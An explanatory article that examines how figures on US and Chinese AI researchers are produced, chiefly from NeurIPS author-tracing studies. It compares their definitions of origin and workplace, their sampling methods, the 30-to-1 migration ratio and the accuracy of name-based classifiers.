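# How Reliable Are the Statistics on American and Chinese AI Talent?

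## What do these statistics count?

Statistics on AI talent are estimates of how the people who do artificial intelligence research are spread among countries. Politicians, companies and newspapers use them mostly to compare the United States with China. Many of the most quoted figures come from a handful of studies that trace the careers of people who publish at a single yearly conference on machine learning, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS. The newest of these studies is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. Its results for the 2025 conference support each of these statements:

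- 57% of the researchers took their first degree in China, and 13% in the United States.
- 41% of them worked in China, and 34% in the United States.
- For every researcher from the United States who worked in China, 30 from China worked in the United States.

Going by the first statement, China has more than four times as many top researchers as the United States, while going by the second, it is slightly ahead. The third gives the impression that Chinese researchers move to the United States and almost nobody moves the other way. All three describe the same people, and they are consistent once it is clear what "from" and "in" mean in each.

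### Where a researcher is from

Official statisticians usually classify people by country of birth or citizenship. The two can differ, so the UN Statistics Division's *Recommendations on Statistics of International Migration and Temporary Mobility* (2025) advises national offices to use both, which gives four groups: citizens and foreigners born in the country, and citizens and foreigners born abroad. The choice can change totals greatly. The UN counted 281 million international migrants worldwide by country of birth. The World Bank left out those who had become citizens of their new country and counted 184 million, according to IOM's *Migration and Migrants*, an overview from the UN's migration agency.

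The gap between counts by birthplace and counts by citizenship depends on each country's rules for acquiring citizenship, according to the OECD's *Foreign-born population*. Under Article 9 of the *Nationality Law of the People's Republic of China* (official English text from the National Immigration Administration), a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and acquires another nationality automatically loses Chinese nationality. A scientist born in China who settles in the United States and becomes a citizen there is therefore still counted as Chinese-born but no longer as a Chinese citizen.

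Ethnicity is a matter of descent, so it does not change when a person moves or changes citizenship. Some European countries use self-reported ethnicity to define their immigrant population, according to the OECD. Articles about AI refer to ethnicity with the phrase "of Chinese descent". Zhang (2025), writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost, reported that half of the 20 US-based researchers on a list of the world's top 100 were of Chinese descent, including Stanford's Fei-Fei Li.

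The studies of NeurIPS authors instead define a researcher's country of origin as the country where the researcher took an undergraduate degree. MacroPolo, the think tank that began the series and closed in 2025, stated this definition in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, and researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the degree "a rough proxy for country of origin". MacroPolo (2019) used looser wording at the start of the series, sorting authors by "country of origin" and then referring to "Chinese-born researchers".

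Classifying researchers by their first degree is practical because they list their degrees on their websites, while few list a birthplace or a passport. It presumably gives the right answer for most people, since most students take a first degree in the country where they grew up. It can err in either direction, though. Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan but took a first degree at Princeton, so this method counts Li as American. It counts a Korean with a bachelor's degree from a Beijing university as Chinese. The totals also depend on what is included in "China". MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* includes Hong Kong but lists Taiwan separately.

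Writers often mix these definitions without saying so. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on a Washington Post article by Damien Ma, uses three in one paragraph about American laboratories. It reports that people of Chinese descent made up at least half of the young Asian researchers at an OpenAI launch, that people from China made up 50% of the first line-up of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, and that people with at least one degree from a Chinese university made up 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5. Comparing the last two figures suggests that Meta relies on Chinese researchers more than three times as heavily as OpenAI does, but some of the gap may come from the change of definition.

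### Where a researcher works, and for whom

The workplace country is where the researcher works or studies at the time of the count. The headquarters country is where the employer has its head office. MacroPolo recorded both, so a researcher in Tencent's American office was listed with the United States as workplace country and China as headquarters country. If an author gave several affiliations on a paper, MacroPolo's staff used the email address to choose one. They also noted which researchers were still graduate students. Without that note, the data would not distinguish a doctoral student at Stanford from a professor there.

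A researcher's workplace better indicates which country's visa rules and job market they depend on, while their employer's headquarters better indicates who directs the work and owns the results.

Output statistics count papers, citations, patents or AI models instead of people. Someone with ten papers counts once in a headcount but may count ten times in a measure of output. Analysts often divide the credit for a paper among its authors, so that each paper counts once. MacroPolo did this to rank institutions, so a paper by one author at Tsinghua and one at Stanford gave each university half a point. The question of address also applies to output, since analysts could credit a paper from a Chinese company's American office to either country.

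### Three invented careers

Suppose a researcher was born in Wuhan, took a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate at Stanford, became an American citizen, and now works in the California office of a Chinese company. Statistics based on birthplace, ethnicity, first degree or employer's headquarters would count this person as Chinese, while those based on citizenship, doctorate or place of work would count them as American. An American official could also fairly call them American-trained because of the doctorate.

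A second researcher is a Chinese American, born in Ohio to parents from China who had already settled there. The researcher earned a degree at Ohio State University and then joined the Beijing laboratory of an American company. Article 5 of China's nationality law, printed in Law and Border's *Nationality Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), denies Chinese nationality to a child born abroad to settled Chinese parents if the child acquires a foreign nationality at birth. This researcher has therefore never been a Chinese citizen, and counts as Chinese only by ethnicity or workplace.

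The other is a Malaysian from a Malay family in Penang who teaches at the National University of Singapore and whose only connection with China is a bachelor's degree from Peking University.

| Definition | Born in Wuhan, works in California | Born in Ohio, works in Beijing | Born in Penang, works in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | China | United States | Malaysia |
| Citizenship | United States | United States | Malaysia |
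| Ethnicity | China | China | Malaysia |
| Undergraduate degree | China | United States | China |
| Workplace | United States | China | Singapore |
| Headquarters | China | United States | Singapore |
| Output, by office address | United States | China | Singapore |

(Ethnicity is not a country, of course. The table follows the habit of headlines that count people of Chinese descent as China's.)

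Had all three published at NeurIPS in 2025, the Wuhan-born researcher would have been among the 57% with Chinese first degrees and the 34% working in the United States, and on the larger side of the 30-to-1 ratio. The Ohio-born researcher would have been among the 13% with American first degrees and the 41% working in China, and on the smaller side of the ratio. The Malaysian researcher would have been counted in the 57% but in neither country's workplace share. A retention rate is the share of researchers with undergraduate degrees from a country who work in that country, so China's rate would have counted the Malaysian as a researcher it failed to retain.

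### Stocks and flows

A stock is the number of people in a place at one time, while a flow is the number who move during a period. The best-known migration totals are stocks. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs defines the international migrant stock as the number of migrants at a given point in time (UN DESA, 2025).

The 30-to-1 ratio is also a stock. It compares people who were in place in 2025, some of whom may have moved twenty years earlier. Ma and Yang nevertheless put it under the heading of talent flows, and journalists made it sound even more like a count of recent moves. The summary line of The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, gives 30 Chinese researchers in the United States for every one in China who "made the opposite journey". A stock of this kind could stay high for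 years after new arrivals had stopped. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, but its fall since then does not show whether fewer Chinese graduates came, more left, or a few more Americans went to China.

The same study reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States "in 2025" and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures appear to compare where people began their studies with where they are now, whatever year they moved, rather than count arrivals and departures in 2025. The study traced 10,280 researchers, according to 凤凰网. Of these, 34% worked in the United States and 13% had American first degrees, a difference of about 2,160 people. For China, 41% worked there and 57% had Chinese first degrees, a difference of about 1,640, or up to 1,750 allowing for rounding.

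### Why analysts count conference authors

No country keeps a census of AI researchers. They need no license, and it is unclear who counts as one. For example, a statistician who trains neural networks at a drug company might or might not count. Employers seldom publish the birthplace or citizenship of their staff. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) counted graduates with AI-relevant degrees and found that nearly half of those with doctorates were not US citizens. The report could assess the demand for AI talent only to a "limited extent". The number of graduates is also a poor measure of the number of researchers, since many graduates go on to other work.

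Every figure therefore uses a stand-in for "AI researcher", usually authorship of a conference paper. Conference papers are the main form of publication in machine learning, whereas researchers in many other sciences present early results at conferences and publish in journals later.

Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors submit an anonymous paper of up to nine pages and enter the full list of authors separately. After the deadline, they may reorder the list but not add or remove anyone. Other researchers read the paper, score it from 1 to 6 and consider the authors' reply. This peer review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. An area chair, usually someone more senior, then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, which a senior area chair checks.

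NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.52%. (Ma and Yang count 5,823 papers, presumably because they include the smaller tracks. One of these, for position papers, accepted 40 of 496 candidates, or about 8%, according to NeurIPS.) Most authors present their work on a poster. A few give a talk, called an oral presentation, and the NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet lists 87 of these. In MacroPolo's terms, everyone with an accepted paper is a top-tier researcher, and everyone whose paper was chosen for an oral presentation is among the most elite, roughly the top 2%.

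Those percentages are shares of submitted papers. Nobody knows how many AI researchers there are in the world, so the share of them that these authors make up is also unknown. The percentages also depend on which submissions the organizers include in the total. ICLR (2026), another large machine learning conference, received 19,525 submissions, accepted 5,355 and reported an acceptance rate of 27.4%. Authors withdrew about 5,000 of the papers before a decision, and the acceptance rate among papers that received a decision was 39%.

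Selection is also noisy. The NeurIPS chairs wrote that growth had forced them to recruit many first-time area chairs, that reviewers did not always know the newer topics, and that some reviewers raised their scores to end an argument with the authors. An accepted paper is therefore decent evidence about a large group of people but weaker evidence about any one of them. Shared authorship weakens it further. The 2025 conference had 25,677 authors, more than four for each paper, and a headcount gives the student who ran one experiment the same weight as the professor who had the idea.

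Even so, author lists have advantages that are rarely found together. They are public, they come out every year, and the work is peer-reviewed. They can also be linked to career histories, because every author needs a current profile on OpenReview, the website that handles the submissions, and the profile's education and career section is public. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reported that Ma and Yang processed these profiles with AI coding tools and had people check the results. MacroPolo's staff had worked from LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources, and found this so slow and costly that they traced a random sample of 867 authors for the 2022 conference.

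The profiles are weak on the entry that determines a researcher's origin, the bachelor's degree. Authors fill in their own profiles, and NeurIPS uses the career section to detect conflicts of interest, looking only at the last three years. The organizers are therefore unlikely to tell an author that a bachelor's degree from 2010 is missing.

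## Where do the best-known figures come from?

The best-known figures come from four counts of NeurIPS authors. The think tank MacroPolo made the first two, for the 2019 and 2022 conferences. After MacroPolo closed, The Economist and Carnegie China, the Carnegie Endowment's research center in East Asia, each made a count for the 2025 conference. Both followed MacroPolo's design, so agreement among the four counts is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate methods. For example, all four miss researchers who never publish.

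### The first counts

MacroPolo belonged to the Paulson Institute, which focuses on relations between the United States and China, according to MIT Technology Review (2024). MacroPolo's first NeurIPS data covered the 2018 conference. Its *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) started from 3,824 authors of papers below the level of an oral presentation. MacroPolo picked out the 1,087 with Chinese surnames, drew 69 of those at random and looked up their education. From this sample, it estimated that 955 of the 3,824 authors, or a quarter, came from China. About 59% of the Chinese researchers worked at American institutions and 33% at Chinese ones.

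A list of surnames is a quick filter, but it gives the share of only one country, so it cannot show how many authors came from India or the United States. The staff also defined origin slightly differently from the later studies. If they could find an author's high school, they used its location instead of that of the first degree. Someone who went from a Beijing high school to Princeton therefore counted as Chinese, but would count as American in the later studies.

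The Global AI Talent Tracker followed in June 2020 and covered the 2019 conference. MacroPolo no longer relied on surnames and instead drew 175 of the 1,428 accepted papers at random, which gave it 675 authors of any origin. According to MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), American institutions employed nearly 60% of them, Chinese institutions 10.6%, and European institutions 10.2%.

By country of first degree, however, China led with 29%, ahead of the United States with 20% and Europe with 17%, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Matt Sheehan was one of the tracker's original authors and now works at the Carnegie Endowment.) The American lead in workplaces therefore depended on people who had first studied elsewhere. Among authors at American institutions, 31% had earned their first degree in the United States,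 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe.

The 2020 results define workplace in two ways. According to the notes under its charts, MacroPolo classifies researchers at American institutions by where their employer has its headquarters, but classifies Chinese graduates by where they physically work. The 59% share for the United States therefore appears to include people at the foreign offices of American companies, such as Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing.

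For the 2022 conference, MacroPolo sampled 186 of the 2,671 papers NeurIPS accepted, covering 867 authors. (The table in MacroPolo's methodology lists 2,761 accepted papers, but only 2,671 fits the acceptance rate printed below it.) China's share of first degrees rose to 47%. The American share was about 18%, according to a news report excerpted by OODA Loop, a technology news site. Sheehan and Zhuang put the workplace shares at 42% for the United States and 28% for China, so the American lead in workplaces had shrunk from 48 percentage points to 14 in three years.

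MacroPolo also found that researchers had become less mobile. In 2022, 42% of them worked outside the country of their first degree, 13 percentage points less than in 2019. MacroPolo called these people "foreign nationals", although it had recorded their degrees and not their nationality. In 2019, nearly all the researchers with Indian first degrees worked abroad, but by 2022 a fifth of them worked in India.

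### How MacroPolo traced an author

MacroPolo kept the same procedure for both editions of the tracker:

1. The staff drew accepted papers at random and took every author of each paper.
2. They looked up each author online.
3. They recorded six items: the university and country of the first degree, the university and country of the graduate degree, the current institution and its country, the country of that institution's headquarters, whether the author was still a graduate student, and whether the author worked in academia or the private sector.
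4. They chose among several affiliations by the author's email address.
5. If an author had more than one graduate degree, they used the highest, even if the author had not finished it.
6. They grouped the countries, with Hong Kong as part of China.

Suppose an author took a bachelor's degree at the University of Hong Kong and a master's at Tsinghua, and is now a doctoral student at Stanford who also works part-time for a company in London. The author's paper lists both affiliations and a Stanford email address. MacroPolo would have recorded China as the country of origin, and the United States as the country of graduate study, workplace and headquarters. It would have left out the master's degree from Tsinghua and the job in London. If the author had used the company's email address, MacroPolo would have recorded the United Kingdom as the country of workplace.

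In MacroPolo's view, drawing papers instead of people made the sample reflect the quality of the papers at the conference and allowed estimates about papers as well as authors. It also made the sample lean toward prolific authors, because someone with five accepted papers is about five times as likely to be included as someone with one. That may be desirable in a study of leading researchers, but it means the sample doesn't count everyone at the conference equally.

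MacroPolo traced all 955 authors whose papers were presented orally in 2022, so those results have no sampling error. It also used every accepted paper to rank institutions, since this required only the affiliations printed on the papers and not a search for each author's education. The university rankings are therefore based on much more data than the country shares.

### Why NeurIPS, and why not citations?

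MacroPolo assumed that top researchers are the most likely to make breakthroughs or apply AI to difficult problems. Its staff acknowledged that some people would rather have a large workforce of less skilled engineers, and took no position in that debate. The tracker thus measures one part of a country's strength in AI, which MacroPolo did not claim was the most important.

They chose NeurIPS because it is reputable and selective, and because it concentrates on theoretical advances in neural networks and deep learning, which had driven much of the recent progress. In the Carnegie Endowment study, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang add that staying with one conference makes the years comparable. This is a good reason to keep using NeurIPS once a series exists, but it does not make the researchers who publish there any more typical of AI researchers in general. The comparison over time also works only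 if the kinds of people who publish there stay roughly the same.

China's share of authors at top AI conferences may be higher than its share of AI talent. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) points out that Chinese scientists often need papers at these conferences to win promotion, and that China's preference for open models may encourage its researchers to publish. Leading American researchers, meanwhile, increasingly work in laboratories that keep their results secret.

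The main alternative was to rank researchers by how often later papers cite their work, but MacroPolo gave several reasons against this. Survey papers are cited often because they are convenient, and a paper on a narrow topic may be cited because there is nothing else to cite. Some researchers form "citation cartels" and cite one another to raise their scores, and cultural biases affect whose work gets noticed. Acceptance at a selective conference depends instead on reviewers, who judge a paper before its citations start to accumulate.

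The staff conceded that reviewers have biases too. NeurIPS used double-blind review, but senior area chairs and program chairs could see authors' names. The staff were less worried about the conference's location, since authors did not have to attend to have a paper accepted, and the 2022 meeting also had a remote option.

Counting accepted NeurIPS papers gives a landmark paper the same weight as one that nobody reads, a drawback that MacroPolo did not dwell on. It also ignores work published elsewhere. 凤凰网 reports that, by the journal Nature's count, the most cited paper of this century is the one on deep residual learning by Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. They presented it at a computer vision conference, so a count of NeurIPS papers would have missed it.

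MacroPolo also observed that studies based on citations tend to give China a much larger share of AI research, particularly if they set a low citation threshold and cover more than 100,000 papers. MacroPolo's choice therefore made China look weaker at the time than the main alternative would have, though this doesn't show which measure is better.

### Two counts of the 2025 conference

The Economist published its count in March 2026. Its journalists drew 600 papers at random, with almost 4,000 authors, and looked up the authors' education using "a mixture of AI and manual search". They found that 51% had a first degree from China and 12% had one from the United States. Nine of the ten universities that produced the most authors were Chinese. Tsinghua accounted for 4% of the authors, compared with 1% for MIT, the leading American university. Among authors at American institutions, about 35%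 had a Chinese first degree, roughly as many as had an American one.

The Economist also reported that about 37% of top researchers worked in Chinese organizations and 32% in American ones. This wording suggests that researchers were counted by where their employer is headquartered, although City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* repeated the 37% figure as the share "based in China".

The workplace shares may also cover a different group of people from the education figures. The country totals in a chart by The Economist add up to 5,763 researchers, including 2,152 in China (37%) and 1,810 in the United States (31%). That total is well above the 4,000 or so authors in the sample and close to the number of papers at the conference. Since The Economist also compared countries by where lead authors worked, the chart may count one lead author per paper. If so, the 37% covers only lead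 authors, while the 51% comes from a sample of all authors, including both students and senior professors.

Carnegie China published its study in September 2026 as version 3.0 of the tracker. Ma directs the center, according to *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' page for a talk Ma gave there. Ma and Yang kept MacroPolo's conference and its definition of origin, but they changed how they identified authors and traced their careers.

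They worked from OpenReview profiles, using AI coding tools that presumably matched different names for the same place, such as "THU" and "Tsinghua Univ." According to Stan, the 40% of authors they traced had "full career histories", from first degree to current employer.

MacroPolo worked in the opposite order, choosing papers first and then searching the web for information about their authors, so it might still trace an author with a sparse profile. Carnegie's group appears to consist of authors whose profiles were already complete. If researchers from some countries fill in their profiles more carefully than others, the countries' shares will be wrong, and a larger sample will not correct them.

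Ma and Yang put China ahead by both first degree and workplace. They also found that China's retention rate had risen from 57% in 2022 to 69%, passing Europe's 60% but remaining below South Korea's 77% and America's 89%.

The ranking of institutions changed even more. Google was first in 2022, but in 2025 Peking University was first and Tsinghua second. KAIST, in South Korea, climbed twelve places to third. The National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University, also in Singapore, from 29th to 16th. ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the top 30.

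Ma and Yang describe the tracker as the only continuous longitudinal study of elite AI talent over the past six years. In most fields, a longitudinal study follows the same people over time. The tracker instead takes a new group of authors from each conference it covers. If China's share goes up, this could be because researchers moved to China, because new researchers began publishing there, or because American researchers stopped publishing. The tracker cannot separate these causes. (Sheehan and Zhuang did follow 100 individuals from the 2019 sample.)

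### The results side by side

| Conference | Study | Authors traced | First degree in China | First degree in US | Working in China | Working in US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | MacroPolo | 675 (175 papers) | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | MacroPolo | 867 (186 papers) | 47% | 18% | 28% | 42% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | The Economist | almost 4,000 (600 papers) | 51% | 12% | about 37%* | about 32%* |
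| NeurIPS 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 | 57% | 13% | 41% | 34% |

*By organization, and possibly for lead authors only.

China has led by first degree in every edition. By workplace, the United States led in 2019 and 2022, and China led in both counts of the 2025 conference. The two counts differ by six points on Chinese first degrees, probably in part because they selected authors differently, but the same country leads each column in both.

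The number of authors working in the United States can rise even as their share falls, because the conference has grown so much. If Carnegie's 34% holds for all 25,677 authors, about 8,700 people working in the United States had papers at the 2025 conference. That is more than twice the 3,824 authors from all countries in MacroPolo's data for 2018. The U.S. share has fallen relative to China's because Chinese authorship grew faster.

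The figures for earlier years also differ slightly between reports. Sheehan and Zhuang give the workplace shares for 2022 as 42% for the United States and 28% for China, but Ma and Yang give 46% and 27% for the same conference. Switching from physical location to headquarters might explain the difference, because it would move the staff of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory from China's total to the American one. Leaving out authors with missing details would not explain it, because that would not lower China's share. The American share fell by 8 points between 2022 and 2025 if the 42% figure is right, and by 12 points if the 46% figure is.

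The 2019 figures have similar discrepancies. MacroPolo reported in 2020 that 53% of the researchers worked outside the country of their first degree, but it later said the share had fallen by 13 points to 42%, which implies a starting figure of 55%. It also reported that 34% of researchers with Chinese first degrees were in China, while Sheehan and Zhuang reported that 37% were at Chinese institutions. None of these differences changes which country leads. But if figures from the same dataset can differ by two to four points, a change of that size between editions is not good evidence of a trend.

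A search for the tracker may also turn up MacroPolo Archive, a website that describes itself as an "independent research platform". Its *Global AI Talent Tracker* is labelled "Version 3.0", like Carnegie's edition, but the results are very different. It puts the share of researchers with Chinese first degrees at 38%, and claims that only 11% of them work in China, down from 16% in 2019. MacroPolo's own figure for 2019 was 34%. The site also describes its 4,622 researchers in one place as authors at NeurIPS 2024 and in another as authors at three conferences, which by its own count accepted 9,087 papers in total. Its figures should not be used as a continuation of MacroPolo's.

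## How do origin and workplace give different leaders?

Among all NeurIPS authors, not just the few who gave oral presentations, China led in 2019, 2022 and 2025 when authors were counted by where they earned their first degree, but only in 2025 when they were counted by where they worked. The rankings differ because many people studied in one country and work in another. A table of origin by workplace shows where those people are, and the Carnegie Endowment study gives enough figures to reconstruct most of that table for the 2025 conference.

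### Origin by workplace

In that study, 57% of the authors took a first degree in China, and 69% of this group worked there. So about 39% of all the authors both studied and worked in China, while 18% studied there and worked abroad. Another 13% took a first degree in the United States, and 89% of this group worked there. That means about 12% of all the authors both studied and worked in the United States, while a little over 1% studied there and worked abroad.

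The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports workplace shares of 40.6% for China and 34.2% for the United States. Authors with a first degree from China make up 39.3 points of China's share, so only about 1% of all authors worked in China without one.

The number of Chinese graduates working in the United States is harder to estimate. The Economist found that about 35% of authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, which would make them 12% of all authors. The business news site KrASIA put the share at 38% for 2022, and Ma and Yang found that it had risen by four points by 2025. Together, these figures imply a share of 42%, which would make them 14% of all authors. The table uses both estimates as a range.

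| | Works in China | Works in the US | Works elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 39% | 12–14% | 3–6% | 57% |
| First degree in the US | about 0.5% | 12% | about 1% | 13% |
| First degree elsewhere | about 1% | 8–11% | 19–21% | 30% |
| Total | 41% | 34% | 25% | 100% |

(These are estimates from rounded figures, so the rows and columns do not add up exactly. The 0.5% comes from the 30-to-1 ratio, discussed below.)

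The claim that China trains more top AI researchers than the United States rests on the totals on the right, 57% against 13%. Much of that lead comes from the size of China's university system. According to 凤凰网, China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020 and the United States about 500,000, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. The ratio among NeurIPS authors is 4.4 to 1, so by this rough comparison China produced only about 30% more of these authors per graduate than the United States did.

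A claim that more top researchers work in China rests on the totals at the bottom, where China's lead is much narrower. The people who both studied and worked in China already outnumber everyone working in the United States, so that lead does not depend on foreigners. Without Chinese graduates, the American share would fall from 34% to between 20% and 22%. The two countries would have tied if about 330 of the Chinese graduates working in China, or one in twelve, had worked in the United States instead.

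Each country can claim a lead mainly because of the Chinese graduates working in the United States, about 1,200 to 1,500 people in the sample. They count toward China's total by origin and the American total by workplace. Either count is legitimate, but comparing the 57% "from China" with the 34% "in the United States" includes these people on both sides.

If leading means attracting people who trained elsewhere, the United States is far ahead. About two-thirds of the authors working there had a foreign first degree, compared with about 3% of those working in China. China has tried to change this over the past two years by introducing a visa for scientists and offering lucrative research grants, according to The Straits Times. These measures are probably too recent to have had much effect on who wrote papers in 2025.

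### The net gain and the net loss

Judging by the rounded shares, the American net gain of 2,145 researchers and the Chinese net loss of 1,729 seem to be just the number of researchers working in each country minus the number who took their first degree there.

The decimals in The Information make it possible to check this closely. In a sample of 10,280, a share of 34.2% is 3,516 people working in the United States. Subtracting the net gain of 2,145 leaves 1,371 people, or 13.3% of the sample, which rounds to the published 13% with American first degrees. For China, 40.6% is 4,174 people. Adding the net loss of 1,729 gives 5,903, or 57.4%, which rounds to the published 57%. It would be a strange coincidence if one year's migration produced both results. (A Chinese share of 57.4% would also bring the top left cell of the table to just under 40%.)

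The American gain is therefore the number of people with foreign first degrees who work in the United States, minus the number of people with American first degrees who work abroad. A researcher who moved from Beijing to Princeton for a doctorate in 2003 and stayed adds one to the net gain reported for 2025. A researcher who made the same move in 2015 and went home in 2025 adds nothing, even though only the second researcher crossed a border that year.

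The size of the gain also depends on how many people the researchers traced. They traced 40% of the 25,677 authors. If they had traced all of them and found the same shares, the American gain would have been about 5,400 and the Chinese loss about 4,300. For the same reason, these counts are not comparable with any calculated from MacroPolo's 867 authors in 2022.

The percentages are roughly comparable. The American share of workplaces exceeded the American share of first degrees by about 28 points in 2022 and 21 points in 2025. China's share of workplaces was 19 points below its share of first degrees in 2022 and still 17 points below in 2025, even though Chinese graduates had become much more likely to work in China. The group of Chinese graduates had grown, so the smaller proportion working abroad still made up nearly as large a share of the conference.

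### The 30-to-1 ratio

The 30-to-1 ratio compares the table's figure for people with Chinese first degrees working in the United States with its figure for people with American first degrees working in China.

If 1,200 to 1,500 Chinese graduates work in the United States, a ratio of 30 to 1 means only 40 to 50 American graduates work in China. Another 20 would have lowered the ratio to about 20 to 1. The 2022 ratio of 46 to 1 appears to rest on even fewer people. In MacroPolo's sample, 42% of the 867 authors worked in the United States, and if 38% of those had Chinese first degrees, that is about 138 people. A ratio of 46 to 1 would then mean three American graduates in China. With four, the ratio would have been 35 to 1, and with two, 69 to 1. The fall from 46 to 30 is therefore very weak evidence that anything changed.

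The 30-to-1 ratio also reflects the sizes of the two groups. There were 4.4 times as many authors with Chinese first degrees as with American ones, so the ratio would be 4.4 to 1 even if both groups were equally likely to work in the other country. Dividing 30 by 4.4 shows that a researcher with a Chinese first degree was about seven times as likely to work in the United States as one with an American first degree was to work in China. That difference is still large, but it is a better measure of how attractive each country is to the other's graduates.

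Because a first degree is used as a stand-in for origin, some of the 40 to 50 "Americans" in China may also be Chinese citizens who went to college in the United States and later came home. If half of them were, there would be 60 Chinese graduates in the United States for every American who had moved to China.

### How well does a first degree identify origin?

Wang (2024), in *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions*, provides some evidence on how common such errors are. Wang looked up where 1,078 tenured or tenure-track computer science professors of Chinese descent at 108 leading American universities had studied. Of these, 152 had a bachelor's degree from the United States, 868 had one from elsewhere, and Wang could not find the degrees of the other 58. Universities in mainland China had awarded 88% of the foreign degrees, or about 764. Among the professors whose degrees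 Wang found, 75% had a first degree from mainland China, 15% from the United States and 10% from somewhere else.

Chinese citizens who leave for the United States at 18 count as American, which makes China's share by origin too low and the American share too high. Those who stay in the United States also raise the American retention rate, while those who return to China lower it because the studies record them as Americans who left.

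Wang's 152 professors with American first degrees include people like this, but also Chinese Americans who grew up in the United States. Even if all 152 had grown up in China, the first-degree method would have missed only one in six of the professors who came from the mainland and studied there or in the United States. If the same proportion applied to NeurIPS authors working in the United States, two or three points would move from the American total by origin to the Chinese one, making the totals about 60% for China and 10% for the United States. This shift is close to an upper limit if the authors resemble the professors, but they may not. Many are still students, and going abroad for a first degree could have become more or less common since the professors were 18.

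Foreign students in China have the opposite effect on the count, and they lower China's retention rate if they go home. The studies do not record nationality, so the size of this error is unknown. It is probably small because very few foreign-trained authors work in China, but a country may attract foreign students more easily than foreign staff.

**Hong Kong and Taiwan.** Ma and Yang presumably kept MacroPolo's rule, which includes Hong Kong in China but not Taiwan. A University of Hong Kong graduate therefore adds to China's total by origin, even if they grew up in Mumbai, while a National Taiwan University graduate does not. Counting Hong Kong outside China, or Taiwan inside it, would change China's share, but probably not by much. About 104 of Wang's professors had first degrees from outside both mainland China and the United States, and that number includes Canada, Singapore, Britain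 and everywhere else as well as Hong Kong and Taiwan.

**Naturalized Americans.** These studies assign origin by first degree, so a Peking University graduate who became an American citizen in 1998 still counts as being of Chinese origin. That is correct if origin means where someone studied, but it is a mistake to treat the 12–14% of authors in the United States with Chinese first degrees as Chinese nationals, for example when estimating how many of them a visa rule would affect. Wang did not record citizenship, but about half of the professors had been on an American faculty since before 2018, long enough for many to have naturalized.

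Wang gathered the data from whatever sources were available online and warned readers not to take it "as gospel". Even so, China leads by 44 points when authors are counted by origin, and the United States would catch up only if nearly two in five of the authors with Chinese first degrees were really American. Errors from using first degrees as a proxy for origin matter much more for small groups, such as Americans in China, and for retention rates.

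### Identification by name

Names are easier to get than degrees, because every paper lists its authors. For the 2018 conference, MacroPolo says it found 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames, looked up 69 of them, and estimated from that sample that 955 of the 1,087 (88%) were from China. Using surnames alone would have put the Chinese share of the 3,824 authors at 28% instead of 25%.

The check covered only 69 people, so MacroPolo gave the estimate a margin of 7.8 percentage points either way, which corresponds to a Chinese share of between 23% and 27%. The check also looked up only people with Chinese surnames. This can show which of them are not from China, but it cannot find people from China whose surnames are not on the list, who might include Uyghurs, Mongols and people who took a foreign spouse's name.

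MacroPolo pointed out two more sources of error. People who went to college in the United States counted as American unless the staff could find their high school, which made the Chinese share too low. The staff also left out some authors with Chinese surnames at Chinese institutions because they could not find where they had studied. This seems more likely to have lowered the Chinese share further than to have raised it, since such authors are probably from China, though MacroPolo suggested that it might partly offset the first error.

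Larger studies use software to classify names. Ming, Shi and Hu (2026), in *NameBERT*, tested several programs on names from academic papers:

| Program | Choosing among | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Name2Nat | 99 countries | 47% |
| NameBERT | 99 countries | 70% |
| NamePrism | 39 groups | 59% |
| NameBERT | 39 groups | 79% |
| EthnicSeer | 12 groups | 68% |
| NameBERT | 12 groups | 81% |

The researchers built NameBERT themselves and trained it on names from the same source as the test, which gave it an advantage. EthnicSeer's creators had reported an accuracy of about 85% on their own data, so a program's published accuracy may not hold for a different set of people. The language model GPT-5 was tested on a smaller sample with similar numbers of names from each country. It chose the right country for 59% of the names and the right group, out of 12, for 79%. Many of the mistakes were between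 neighboring countries where people have similar names, such as Russia and Ukraine.

These averages cover the whole world, and Chinese names are easier to recognize than most. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, built a classifier for Chinese names alone from public lists of common names and corrected it by hand. About 90% of the names it marked as Chinese were Chinese, and it found about 91% of the Chinese names. Dunivin measured this against approximate labels, so the true accuracy could be somewhat different. When a classifier wrongly includes about as many names as it misses, the errors nearly cancel out, so the total can be almost right even if one in ten people on the list should not be there.

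However, a name does not show which country someone is from. Ming and colleagues found the name "Y. Wang" in 14 countries, with 56.5% of the cases in China. NameBERT classifies every Y. Wang as Chinese, with 55% confidence. This works reasonably well for estimating totals, but for an individual it is little better than a coin toss. About 12% of the entries for authors at American institutions also abbreviated the first name, which removes one of the few clues to origin, such as whether "Y." stands for Yifan or Yvonne.

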